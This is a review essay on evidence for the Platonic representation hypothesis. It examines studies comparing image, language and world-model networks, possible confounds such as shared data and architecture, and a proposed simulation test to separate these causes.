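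Shi and colleagues point out that the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024, so at least part of the fall in agreement comes from making a finer comparison. But the finer comparison didn't have the same effect on models trained on the same kind of data. Image and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. More detailed captions didn't remove this difference, since agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Among recent language models, those with better reasoning scores no longer agreed more closely with image models.

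Koepke and colleagues compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that every species lives in its own perceptual world. It also fits Dennett's and Gładziejewski's views, because pose and make are both real patterns and a learner's data determine which is more useful to it.

### More alike before training

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models with one another on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.864 between networks with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435. They conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared architecture, and that training makes them less similar.

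Every network in this comparison received the same text. Random networks preserve the identity of words, which is why they had also produced readable features, so two of them will group similar prompts together without having learned anything. An untrained image network and an untrained language network have no common input to preserve. The result is a good reason to use untrained networks as a baseline when comparing language models, but it doesn't explain agreement between image networks and language networks. Usama and Chang also used raw CKA with only 800 items and thousands of activations per layer, so chance similarity may differ between the trained and untrained groups.

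In their second comparison, Usama and Chang divide each network at the first layer where a probe can predict, better than chance, whether the network's answer will be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They infer that models encode questions similarly but reason differently. But the later layers also prepare the next token, and these models have different vocabularies and often give different answers, so activations there could diverge even if the models reasoned the same way. They also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 and suggests that the result depends heavily on how one groups the layers.

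A third finding is that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). If models converge because they represent reality correctly, as the Platonic hypothesis holds, we would expect them to be more alike on the problems they get right. The pattern reversed in mathematics, perhaps because there are fewer ways to solve a problem correctly.

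### Predicting simulated worlds

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict what will happen next in a simulated environment, such as a maze or a table with a rope on it. Each predictor received its view of the scene through a different image network, whose weights stayed fixed. Three of the image networks (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) were transformers, and the fourth, ResNet, was convolutional.

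Over ten rounds of training, the predictors that used transformers generally became more like a reference predictor based on DINOv2, while the one that used ResNet remained unlike it. The similarity usually dropped when the predictors began to transform their input, then often rose again as they learned to predict, so it wasn't simply left over from the image networks.

This is some evidence that a shared world can make predictors converge even when their inputs differ. However, all the predictors had the same architecture and were trained on the same environments, so shared design and shared data could also have caused the convergence. The ResNet result is ambiguous too. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture, but the ResNet version was also much worse at planning. It succeeded at pushing an object into place 26% of the time, against 90% for the reference, and Huh and colleagues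 would expect a weak model to differ from the strong ones.

### What agreement is evidence for

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the Platonic hypothesis as the claim that every kind of observation has a common cause, a single hidden space that generates them all. But models have other causes in common, so their agreement supports a shared world only to the extent that those other causes would not have produced it anyway.

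Suppose the odds are even that two models have found a pattern in the world rather than quirks of their overlapping datasets. If they would agree 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second, seeing them agree raises the probability that they have found a pattern in the world only from 50% to 53%. If they had learned from unrelated sources, and would agree only 10% of the time without having found such a pattern, the same observation would raise it to 90%. This is why Ladyman's standard for accepting an object requires independent kinds of measurement.

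Current models are far from independent:

- **Data.** Image and language models learn from overlapping parts of the internet, and Koepke and colleagues think this is enough to explain the agreement on broad categories. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones. More data about a word should reduce errors about the thing it names, but should also teach both models the same habits of writers, so the result fits either explanation.
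- **Architecture.** Most of the models are transformers. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers favour designs that suit existing hardware and behave in human-like ways, which could produce convergence by itself.
- **Labelling.** CLIP, an image model trained with captions, agrees more with language models than other image models do. Captions record what people thought worth mentioning. DINOv2 trains without captions or labels and still shows some agreement, so labelling can't be the whole explanation.

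Bangachev and colleagues also found that features from sparse autoencoders often match better between image and language models than the raw activations do. They suggest that the models represent the same attributes for each object but weight them differently. That would explain why there is more agreement on which objects are neighbours than on the distances between them. However, two autoencoders trained on the same model differ in many of their features.

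Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because two networks can learn from the same world and still score poorly on agreement. Shi and colleagues repeatedly trained a simple linear network to compress and rebuild samples from one source. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, networks that started from different weights ended up with different distances between items, and no pair of runs met the researchers' standard for agreement, even with unlimited data. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

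Philosophers have objected to the inference that models with similar representations have converged on reality itself. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but argues that events in the world aren't representations, so a representation can't converge to them. The objection is weaker against the claim that models converge only on the statistics of those events.

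Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise a harder problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a state occurs when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light, something must make the state represent dogs and not "dogs or dimly lit horses". Two networks that make the same mistake would agree perfectly. Landau and Keren think what the state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it, which measures of similarity don't capture.

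### A test that would separate the causes

A simulation could vary the possible causes of agreement one at a time. Two simulated worlds would contain the same objects but different associations, with bells usually near ladders in the first and near lamps in the second. The recording procedure would also be biased, for example by keeping too many scenes with a bell beside a drum, or too many with a bell beside a rope. In each pair of networks, one would learn from pictures and the other from lists of symbols, without captions written by people.

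| What the pair tests | World | Recording habit | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | Same | Different | Different |
| The data | Different | Same | Different |
| The architecture | Different | Different | Same |

After training, researchers would show each network single objects and record which others it places nearby. They would choose the layers in advance and compare the agreement scores with those of untrained copies and of a pair that shares nothing. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that the networks in the first row will agree most, and that their lead will grow as they get larger. If the second row scores as high, agreement between models is no better evidence about the world than about how people collected the data. Researchers could also measure the effect of labelling by giving some of the networks labels chosen by people.

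The researchers could then move the bells from the ladders to the lamps and continue training. If the agreement came from the world, both networks' representations of bells should move closer to their representations of lamps, and changing only the recording habit should have much less effect.

Outside a simulation, researchers can't train a model on an internet that describes a different world, but they can reduce the overlap between models' training data. For example, they could train one network on satellite images and another on weather station readings, and match the two datasets by time and place instead of by captions. Agreement between the networks would be much harder to attribute to writers' habits, although people would still have chosen where to put the stations.
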